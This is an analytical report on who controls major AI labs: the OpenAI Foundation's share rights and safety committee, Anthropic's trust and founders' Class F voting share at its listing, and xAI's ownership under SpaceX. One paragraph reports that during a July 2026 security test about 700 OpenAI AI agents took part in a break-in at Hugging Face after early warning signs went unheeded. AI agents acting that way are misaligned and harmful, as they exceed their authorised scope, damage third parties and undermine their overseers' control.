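The Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint directors and also let it remove them. When the company sells new shares to investors, the Foundation's claim on profits shrinks, but it keeps these rights.

Under the agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares, or issue most new kinds of share that would carry a vote on directors.

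The other shareholders have one power over the board, which is to vote to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the certificate, removal takes a two-thirds vote of all shareholders, and the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation appoints the replacements.

If each share carries one vote on a removal, the Foundation can't block one with its 22.3 percent alone. It would need support from holders of another 11 percent, or from Microsoft. To pass a removal against the Foundation's wishes, owners of about 86 percent of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. That would be hard to achieve, but each new round of funding makes it slightly easier.

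The attorneys general also required that:

- the company and the Foundation have the same mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity;
- the company's directors consider only that mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security;
- a Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds;
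- the committee's chairman stay off the company's board, and a second Foundation director leave it within a year;
- most of the company's directors be independent;
- the company publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The attorneys general can go to court to enforce these conditions. But the Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares. California's attorney general would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agreed to a change of control, and the agreement gives him no explicit veto. He would have to persuade a court that the directors had betrayed the charity's purpose.

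### Whether anyone uses the power

The Foundation and the company have almost the same directors. In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

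Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. This goes too far, since the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023. But he returned within days after staff and investors rebelled, which suggests that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive may give a board little power if staff and investors want him to stay.

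Firing him became harder in October 2025. It now requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The newsletter cites a document by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Elon Musk. The Foundation could get around this rule by replacing the company's directors first, but the two boards have mostly the same members, and directors who opposed firing him would be unlikely to replace themselves.

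There is better evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. In May 2026 Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said that nobody had resisted. He was in a position to know, but he has an interest in showing that his committee matters, and the public doesn't know which models he meant.

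A cyberattack by OpenAI's own models in July 2026 raised more doubts. During a security test, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but said there was no need to stop it. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July after fixing a server that the agents had crashed. The attack came days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the safety committee about the early signs. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

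In September 2026, Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on 20 commitments from the agreements. It marked five as met and eight as "presumed compliant", which mostly means that nothing public suggests a breach. It judged three potentially breached and one partly met, and could not yet judge the other three. The grades come from a critic, but they show that even with published conditions and determined lawyers, outsiders could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments.

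By then OpenAI had not named the second director who would leave the company's board, although it still had until late October. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer, to both boards.

### Did the restructuring weaken the mission?

Critics say that OpenAI's restructuring weakened the company's duty to put its mission first. Not For Private Gain told the attorneys general in May 2025 that the old subsidiary's operating agreement put the charitable purpose above profit in every decision. The new company's directors must put the mission first only on safety and security, and may balance it against shareholders' interests on everything else, such as lobbying or pricing.

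The committee's power therefore depends largely on what counts as a safety and security decision. OpenAI has not published its definition, the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. A contract with the Pentagon, for example, is arguably either a safety decision or ordinary business, and the committee would have no right to stop it in the second case.

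Critics also object to the end of the profit caps. Under the old structure, if OpenAI became extremely profitable, nearly all the extra money would have gone to the charity.

Whether the Foundation lost money from the change depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the nonprofit had been entitled to 2 percent of payouts up to a combined cap of $1 trillion and everything above it.

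| Total payouts | Nonprofit under the old terms | Foundation with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these numbers, the new terms are better for the Foundation until payouts reach about $1.3 trillion, and the old ones are better after that. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would help make up the difference, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed over caution.

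OpenAI rejects the charge. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, a letter sent to Bonta in May 2025, its lawyers wrote that a coalition of nonprofits and labour leaders had "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus. The same month, OpenAI said that capped profits had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but made less sense with many strong competitors. It described the change as a simpler capital structure, not a sale.

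The argument about competition is reasonable, but if competition makes profits above the caps unlikely, keeping the caps would have cost investors little. Investors might still have disliked the caps for being complicated or for making shares hard to sell on a stock exchange. But investors probably also thought enormous profits were possible, and the caps were designed for that case.

The final arrangement is clearly better for the charity than OpenAI's December 2024 proposal, as even Not For Private Gain concedes. Compared with the 2019 structure, the Foundation has less authority over the company but much more money in most scenarios. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, about half a percent of its wealth.

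### The Charter and the changing role of AGI

OpenAI's official purpose has changed since 2015. Its original certificate of incorporation said the nonprofit would fund AI research and seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable". A later version replaced these aims with that of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

Building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose, but the nonprofit could in principle pursue it without building anything. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as once saying that the true mission was for AGI to go well for humanity, and that OpenAI didn't have to be the one to build it.

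OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also promises that if a safety-conscious project with similar values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

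The attorneys general required the new company to adopt the Charter as its principles. But the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it isn't in the certificate, so it is probably not legally binding. OpenAI hasn't explained how it would carry out the promise, and it would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and shared its values, so it has risked little by leaving the promise on its website.

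The company describes itself differently to investors. Its announcement of the $122 billion round calls OpenAI "the core infrastructure for AI" and describes a plan to combine its products into one "superapp", but doesn't mention AGI. This suggests which goal the company thinks will attract money, but because the announcement is marketing, it doesn't show that OpenAI has abandoned its larger goal.

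OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft originally excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and reserved it for the nonprofit to govern. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to protect the mission, but it also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare success early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a test of whether OpenAI's systems could generate $100 billion in profits, which is a useful measure for investors but an odd way to define intelligence.

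The October 2025 agreement requires an independent panel to verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, through 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft was originally barred from having AGI, but the arrival of AGI is now a date in its licensing contract. The nonprofit also lost its special right to govern the technology, apart from its powers over safety and the board. The panel at least prevents either company from deciding alone whether AGI has been reached. That could matter soon, because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

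### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and was one of its main early donors. He left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, and runs xAI, a competitor. He accuses OpenAI's leaders of betraying the charity he gave money to. The attorneys general accepted OpenAI's restructuring after a review that took more than a year in Delaware. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff then called it "a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

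The dispute also made some of the founders' private messages public. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI promised to seek to open-source its technology, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 because it undermines Musk's complaint that the company betrayed its commitment to openness. The exchange also shows that the founders' public promise was already weaker than it sounded.

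The evidence about the safety committee and the rule on firing Altman became public when the case went to trial in spring 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so this may have been a fair description of its staff. But the Foundation's most important remaining power is over safety, which makes this a strange description for its own chairman to give.

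The lawsuit had not undone the restructuring by September 2026. The Foundation still held its Class N shares and its power to appoint directors, and nobody had amended the company's certificate.

### Two revenue figures

In March 2026 OpenAI announced revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year at that rate. By mid-August the press was reporting annualised revenue of over $40 billion. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion, while another report gave a figure near $50 billion, excluding sales by cloud partners.

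Both September figures could be right. Companies such as Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's models to their own customers. If a customer pays Microsoft $100 for access and Microsoft passes $20 to OpenAI, one could count either $100 or $20 as OpenAI's revenue. Accounting rules generally let a company count the full price only if it controls the service before the customer gets it. Auditors would have to check the contracts to see which figure the rules allow.

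OpenAI's growth rate suggests that the lower figure is closer to what the August reports were measuring. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said annualised revenue rose 20 percent from June to July. If revenue had kept growing at that rate from $40 billion in mid-August, it would have reached about $53 billion by the end of September. Reaching $70 billion would have taken growth of 75 percent in under seven weeks. The $70 billion figure seems likely to include more kinds of sales, though OpenAI may have had an extraordinary September.

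Both numbers are annualised revenue, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, that can be far more than it earned over the past year. Annualised revenue also doesn't measure profit, and OpenAI spends enormous sums on computing.

These figures show that OpenAI's sales grew very fast in 2026, because even the lower one is about double the March rate. But the higher figure is 40 percent above the lower one, so a lab could appear to overtake a rival just by counting sales differently. The figures are therefore too imprecise to rank OpenAI against a rival.

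### What the draft prospectus would add

A published prospectus would settle the revenue question and show how much OpenAI loses, but it might not name Amazon as a shareholder. The ownership table lists only shareholders with more than 5 percent. Amazon's full $50 billion would buy about 5.9 percent of the company, but its unconditional $15 billion would buy less than 2 percent, so whether Amazon appeared could depend on when OpenAI filed.

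The prospectus should also explain whether the Foundation will keep its Class N powers after a listing. It might attach the Microsoft agreement and the warrant terms, perhaps with parts blacked out. The safety committee's reasons for its decisions could stay hidden, since securities law mainly requires companies to disclose what investors need to know.

The reason for the delay is uncertain. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not list that year and that, "given everything happening with safety", going public then would be ill-advised. But Dina described reports in June that OpenAI was considering 2027 and that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Those reports came before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have been the original reason, although it may have made the decision easier.

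OpenAI can keep its draft filing confidential until shortly before it sells shares. SEC rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors, so the public may have only a few weeks to read it before trading begins.

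## Anthropic before and after its prospectus

In 2021, seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. It sent a confidential draft prospectus to the SEC on 1 June 2026, published a version on 26 October and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. The offering price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

Before the prospectus, outsiders knew that a trust with no financial stake was gaining the power to choose most of Anthropic's directors, but they didn't know who held the other votes. The prospectus showed that the founders, who each own little more than 1 percent of the company, can together decide ordinary shareholder votes. It is harder to establish who could take away the trust's powers, which researchers had been asking about since at least 2024.

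### What outsiders knew before October 2026

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its certificate of incorporation must state a public purpose. Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 version, which committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". By 2023 Anthropic had changed the ending to "the long-term benefit of humanity". Neither version mentions general AI, and both are so broad that almost any decision to release or withhold a model could fit them.

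Only stockholders can elect or remove Anthropic's directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which the company published in 2023, argues that the public bears many of the risks of AI but has no contract through which to bargain over them. Anthropic therefore created the trust, a stockholder whose job is to weigh the public's interests alongside those of investors.

The trust was to have five trustees who would own no shares in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. It received a new class of stock, Class T, which let it elect and remove a growing number of directors, rising to a majority within four years. Anthropic's outside lawyers, who helped design the trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful.

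The company also disclosed that, because the trust was an experiment, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic didn't say how large. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies on the site AI Lab Watch, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

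Stein-Perlman then obtained the certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware. He explained in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that changing the trust's powers in that document required both a supermajority of stockholder votes and the support of 75 percent of the board. The board requirement gave the trust strong protection because, once it had chosen three of the five directors, any change would need four directors' votes, including at least two from directors the trust had chosen.

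Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the stockholder threshold as 85 percent of the votes from November 2025. An AI model checks the site's entries against their sources, so this figure still needs confirmation.

Stein-Perlman could not tell from the certificate who held the voting stock, and the trustees' detailed rules were in a separate Trust Agreement that Anthropic had not published. He also worried about a provision that let the company and some long-standing stockholders enforce the agreement. Someone later told him that the provision was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, but he had not verified this claim.

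People also disagreed about whether the trust could cause a crisis like Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (2023), a spokesperson said the trust could not remove the chief executive. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried investors and clients that such a crisis couldn't happen at Anthropic, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to the company while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could happen there. She was probably right, because a trust that chooses most of the directors can choose directors willing to fire the chief executive.

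The trust was slow to use its powers. By mid-2024 two of its first five trustees had left, and it had neither replaced them nor filled an empty board seat. It seems to have gained the right to choose a majority of directors around November 2024, but its appointees became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, joined the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's record that year, answered "kinda" to his own question of whether it really elected a majority. The delay is only weak evidence that the trust lacked power, since trustees who were happy with the company would have had little reason to hurry.

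### The five classes of share

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Reuters saw a copy of the filing in September and reported that the seven founders would control a company called Founder LLC, which would hold a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The prospectus, published a month after that report, confirmed this arrangement, which is its most important feature.

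NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out the classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9 percent on general matters |
| N | Strategic partners | Yes | None on general matters, except where the law requires |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | No | 50.1 percent on general matters |
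| T | The trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |

The strategic partners include Amazon and Google, though the size of Google's stake became public only through court filings. In 2024, Time raised the concern that big technology companies might use their investments to pressure Anthropic. The prospectus shows that they can't do so by voting, but Anthropic also depends on them for computing power.

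The Class F share's votes adjust to keep it at 50.1 percent of the total however many Class A shares Anthropic issues, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides, so any four of the seven can direct the share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of the LLC.

The founders' economic stakes are much smaller. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million Class A shares for each of them, or about 3.6 percent of that class before the offering. But Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, counting every class and every option or note that could become a share. On that basis, each founder owns about 1.3 percent after the offering. Four people with about 5 percent of the economic interest can therefore win any general shareholder vote.

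The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* had put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2 percent in September. That estimate was closer to his share of the whole company than the prospectus's 3.6 percent figure, which covers only one class of shares.

The founders lose the Class F share if fewer than three eligible members remain for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic must then wait another 450 days before taking the share back without payment. While at least three founders remain, they keep the full 50.1 percent, so two of the last three could one day direct it.

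After the Class F share ends, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover because a buyer can't replace the whole board at one meeting. The trust will keep its right to choose a majority of the board as long as the Class T share still exists.

### Who decides what

The trust alone elects the trust-appointed directors, and neither the founders' 50.1 percent nor public shareholders' votes count. The trust can also remove these directors. It needs at least four of the seven board seats for a majority.

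The founders decide who fills the other seats. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, but it could appoint directors who would. If they refused, it could remove them and appoint others. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely for his newsletter, describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest. If the trust held four of seven seats and couldn't rely on one of them, it would not have a dependable majority.

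If a pension fund proposed that Anthropic publish more about its safety tests, and every shareholder except the founders supported it, the proposal would fail with 39 percent in favour. The founders have about 61 percent of the total vote. Their own Class A shares carry 11 percent, or about 1.6 percent per founder, and the Class F share carries the rest.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Public shareholders would then have a lot of influence over the result. But a proposal that passes is often only advisory, so the board could still ignore it.

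**Changing the trust's powers.** The board must normally approve a change to the certificate before shareholders vote on it. The trust chooses most of the board, so the founders would need the support of at least some of its appointees. If the old requirement of 75 percent of directors still applied, a board of seven would need six votes in favor, including at least three from the trust's four appointees.

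Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is plausible because the new Class E shares give employees votes on limited matters, and the trust's powers would be an obvious one. There is also a precedent in the old certificate, which until late 2025 apparently offered a second way to change the trust, through majorities of the founders and of the preferred stockholders, according to Longterm Wiki.

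But the share classes don't prove Mowshowitz right. Proof would have to come from the clause that sets the vote needed to change Class T rights, or from the rules for changing the Trust Agreement. Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment but doesn't list them. "Overrule" could also mean anything from reversing one decision to abolishing the trust.

If the 85 percent threshold still applied after the listing and the Class F share counted towards it, the founders would be about 24 points short of it. They would need roughly three-fifths of the remaining votes, and it is unclear whether employees hold that many. On the same assumptions, the founders could block any attempt by other shareholders to abolish the trust. That would answer much of the criticism, made in a paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June, that a supermajority of investors could end the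 trust. The paper still described Anthropic's structure as preferable to OpenAI's.

### The offering and the placement

Anthropic sold 956.4 million shares at $83 each, and its founders sold another 23.6 million. Together, these sales brought in $81.3 billion, making the offering the largest share offering ever. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reports that Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares in a private placement to companies including Google, Microsoft and the chip designers AMD and Nvidia. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of the privately placed shares.

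Google and Microsoft also rent computing power to Anthropic and sell AI models that compete with Claude. Nvidia designs chips that Anthropic rents through cloud companies. Some of the placement money will therefore return to the investors as payment for computing, as it will at OpenAI.

Each founder sold about $280 million of shares, or 1.4 percent of their holding, and kept nearly $20 billion worth. Public investors bought about 5 percent of the company.

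The prospectus also showed that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, contrary to the impression that it was burning through investors' money. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic nevertheless reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for that half-year. About $72 billion of the loss came from accounting charges. The company had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and when its valuation rose, the notes became more valuable and it had to record the increase as a loss. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* wrongly blames the loss mainly on the cost of computing, on which Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion in those six months.

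In the third quarter, revenue grew 47 percent to nearly $17 billion, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Operating results exclude the charges on the notes, so they are a better guide to the business than the net loss.

### Commitments of about $900 billion

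Anthropic has promised to spend far more on computing than it has raised. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) puts the total at about $900.9 billion, citing the latest version of the filing. Mowshowitz put it at roughly $800 billion in October. Anthropic may have signed new contracts since, or the two figures may count different things.

More than $450 billion of this falls due by 2030, including more than $70 billion within 12 months, and another $450 billion falls due by 2045. The cloud contracts include $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. Anthropic has to pay all three whether or not it uses the computing power, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes.

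In October Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 11 years of sales at that rate. Its cash at the end of June and the proceeds of the offering and placement come to about $237 billion, before subtracting fees and any spending since June. That easily covers the first year's payments but only about half of what is due by 2030. Customers, lenders or new investors will have to supply the rest.

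Anthropic's suppliers are also taking risks. The company warned that some of them rely on loans to buy chips and build data centres, and that they might deliver late, charge more or fail to deliver if they can no longer borrow. A supplier that needs Anthropic's payments to service its debts has less power over the company than the size of their contracts suggests.

### Aims and the pace of development

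In its prospectus, Anthropic presented its mission as a commercial advantage that helps it attract talent. It warned that its culture could suffer if competition, rapid growth or the departure of senior staff caused it to lose sight of that mission. It also warned that AI could create catastrophic or existential risks for humanity, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*.

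Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays this danger down. He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and that the company tries to sound as normal as possible. Anthropic has been blunter elsewhere, warning that AI could one day kill up to 8 billion people. But the milder tone isn't good evidence that its leaders have changed their minds, because lawyers help write a prospectus, and its purpose is to sell shares without inviting lawsuits.

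Anthropic also warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this hurt the share price. The warning would help the company defend itself if shareholders complained about a delay, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything.

In September 2026 Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI labs, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. According to Mowshowitz, the company took the same position in its prospectus, accepting the evaluators but making the other two steps depend on its competitors. Someone who read only the essay's title might have expected Anthropic to slow down soon.

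By contrast, Mowshowitz reports that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to do more and more of the work of building better AI. Anthropic said it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. A company usually has more to lose from misleading investors about its plans than from making an optimistic speech, so the plan is some of the best evidence of what Anthropic is trying to build.

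Amodei would answer that leading the field and making it safer go together. When trading opened, he repeated his line about a race to the top on standards. NDTV's opinion article *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* objects that the company justifies risky work on self-improving AI by the need to stay ahead of the "least cautious actors". The objection is fair because Anthropic could use that argument to justify almost any speed. Anthropic's argument would be more convincing if the company said how large a lead is enough and what it would do with that lead.

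Anthropic's computing contracts make a long pause in training new models expensive. The payments due in the first year average nearly $6 billion a month, while October's revenue was about $6.8 billion. Anthropic could still sell its existing models during a pause, and it has enough cash to survive a few months of weak sales. A pause of several years would be much harder, because the payments grow and customers would probably move to competitors.

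### Protecting the mission or the founders

Defenders of the structure argue that Anthropic couldn't keep its promises if ordinary investors controlled it. People who buy shares in a $1.5 trillion company generally want it to grow, and with enough votes they could replace directors who held back a profitable model. The founders' votes and the trust's seats prevent that. They also make it very hard for someone with other aims to buy control of the company.

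Anthropic's founders control it as a group, which is another point in its favour. The Straits Times contrasts this with SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls alone. Amodei would need the backing of at least three of his co-founders to direct the Class F share.

Critics doubt that the group will disagree often. The NDTV article warns of groupthink among seven people who have worked together for years, and cites former employees who found it difficult to challenge the company's view of existential risk. Each founder's fortune also depends on Anthropic's growth. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company told investors that the founders' interests might differ from those of other shareholders and that the structure could make it harder to remove directors.

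The founders' best response to concerns about their financial motives is that they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. This lowers their personal stake in the share price, but someone who plans to give billions to charity may still want to give as much as possible. A founder who keeps the other 20 percent would also have about $4 billion.

Their best reply on power is the trust, which stops the founders from choosing a majority of the board. But there is reason to doubt how independent a check it will be, because Anthropic's board picked the first trustees. One of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, left in 2024. The trustees now include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and the chairman, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's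 appointment, it emphasised that trustees hold no equity and don't share in its profits. That removes one reason to favour investors, but it doesn't give the trustees the expertise to challenge the founders on a dangerous model.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because one shareholder, the trust, elects most of its directors. Controlled companies don't need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on its nominating committee. The trust is a check on management, but its power to elect most of the board also allows a senior manager to help nominate directors.

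The creation of the Class F share is the most revealing case so far. Anthropic's directors would normally have had to approve it, and the trust's appointees were already a majority of the board by September, when the press reported that the company was preparing the share. They may reasonably have decided that founders who care about safety were better guardians than public shareholders. But they let the founders secure control of every general shareholder vote, possibly for decades.

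The structure therefore gives the founders a lot of freedom to slow down. If they choose not to, only the trust can make them, and outsiders have not yet seen it try. Outsiders would at least learn quickly if the trust removed a director, because American listed companies generally have to report a director's departure within four business days.

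## xAI and the Gulf state funds that invest in American labs

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023. It is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, which listed its shares on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. SpaceX's prospectus shows that Musk has more than four-fifths of the votes and that the company's AI division loses billions of dollars a year. The prospectus reveals very little about the Gulf state funds that helped pay for xAI, because none of them appears in its table of shareholders.

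Funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Meanwhile, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia were asking the US government for advanced American chips. No public record shows that any of these funds controls a lab, but a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars may still care what its likely investors want.

### From benefit corporation to rocket company

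Musk set up xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Anthropic's. According to The Decoder, its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole." Under Nevada law, it was also expected to report on that impact every year.

xAI gave up this status in 2024 without announcing it, according to a CNBC report summarised on Dailymotion. A campaign group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the change in xAI's corporate filings. xAI had never published an impact report. As late as May 2025, Musk's lawyer was still calling it a public benefit corporation in court papers for the lawsuit against OpenAI. If his own lawyer didn't notice the change, the duty probably had little effect on how xAI worked.

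xAI's early funding records also disclosed little. In December 2023, a Form D, the notice of a private fundraising, showed that xAI was seeking $1 billion and had raised about $135 million. Another, a year later, reported $6 billion from 97 unnamed investors. xAI named some of them, including MGX of Abu Dhabi and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), but did not disclose how much each had invested. Outsiders therefore had a reliable total but could not tell how much of it came from each investor.

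Some Gulf investors came to own part of xAI indirectly, by investing in Twitter. When Musk bought Twitter in 2022, QIA committed $375 million to the deal, and the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal kept his existing shares. Musk renamed the company X. xAI took over X in March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. Investors who kept their shares through both takeovers ended up owning part of SpaceX, and through it part of xAI.

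### Musk's votes

SpaceX filed its prospectus confidentially on 1 April 2026 and made it public on 20 May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The public had 23 days to read it before trading began. Reuters had seen leaked excerpts in April, and its figures for SpaceX's 2025 revenue and loss matched the published ones.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus dated 3 June, puts Musk's share of the votes after the offering at 84.4 percent in the ownership table and 82.4 percent on the cover. The table counts 350 million shares that Musk could get by exercising options, which the cover leaves out. The cover also uses a slightly different total number of shares. The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control* reported that Musk would "retain 85.1 percent" of the votes, but that was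 his share before the offering.

Musk owns about 40 percent of the company, excluding his options and shares he hasn't yet earned. His share of the votes is larger because his Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares sold to the public carry one. Class B holders also elect 51 percent of the directors by themselves, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. He holds more than 90 percent of the Class B shares, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent. At Anthropic, by comparison, at least four founders must agree before they can use their joint majority.

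About a fifth of all the votes come from shares that Musk can vote now but may not keep. He keeps 1 billion of them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. Another 302 million depend on market values and on data centres beyond Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. He would have about 79 percent of the votes without these shares, so they make little difference now, but they would help him keep control if he sold many of his others.

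### Investors too small for the table

Valor Equity Partners has the largest holding listed in SpaceX's prospectus after Musk's. Antonio Gracias, a longtime Musk ally who sits on SpaceX's board, runs the investment firm. Bloomberg Law's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) puts Valor's stake at 4 percent of the company. The stake carries less than 1 percent of the votes.

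Valor is also one of xAI's most important suppliers. Under three leases, an xAI subsidiary will pay it about $20.2 billion for computing equipment, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. xAI paid $1.9 billion of this in the first four months of 2026.

The prospectus lists 30 Valor entities that hold the shares but doesn't name the investors behind them. Gulf funds could be among them, though there is no particular evidence that they are.

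The 5 percent threshold for SpaceX's ownership table came to about $47 billion of Class A shares at the offering price of $135, so a state fund could have owned $40 billion of them without being listed.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gulf Investors Shape Wall Street's Biggest-Ever IPO* (2026) calls Gulf investors "the backbone" of SpaceX's offering and cites the prospectus as part of its evidence. But the ownership table in the June version lists no Gulf fund. SpaceX wrote that version before it sold the shares, and Gulf funds may well have bought many of them. Better evidence should come from the quarterly reports that large investment managers file on their American shares. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) already files these reports.

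### Who pays for xAI now

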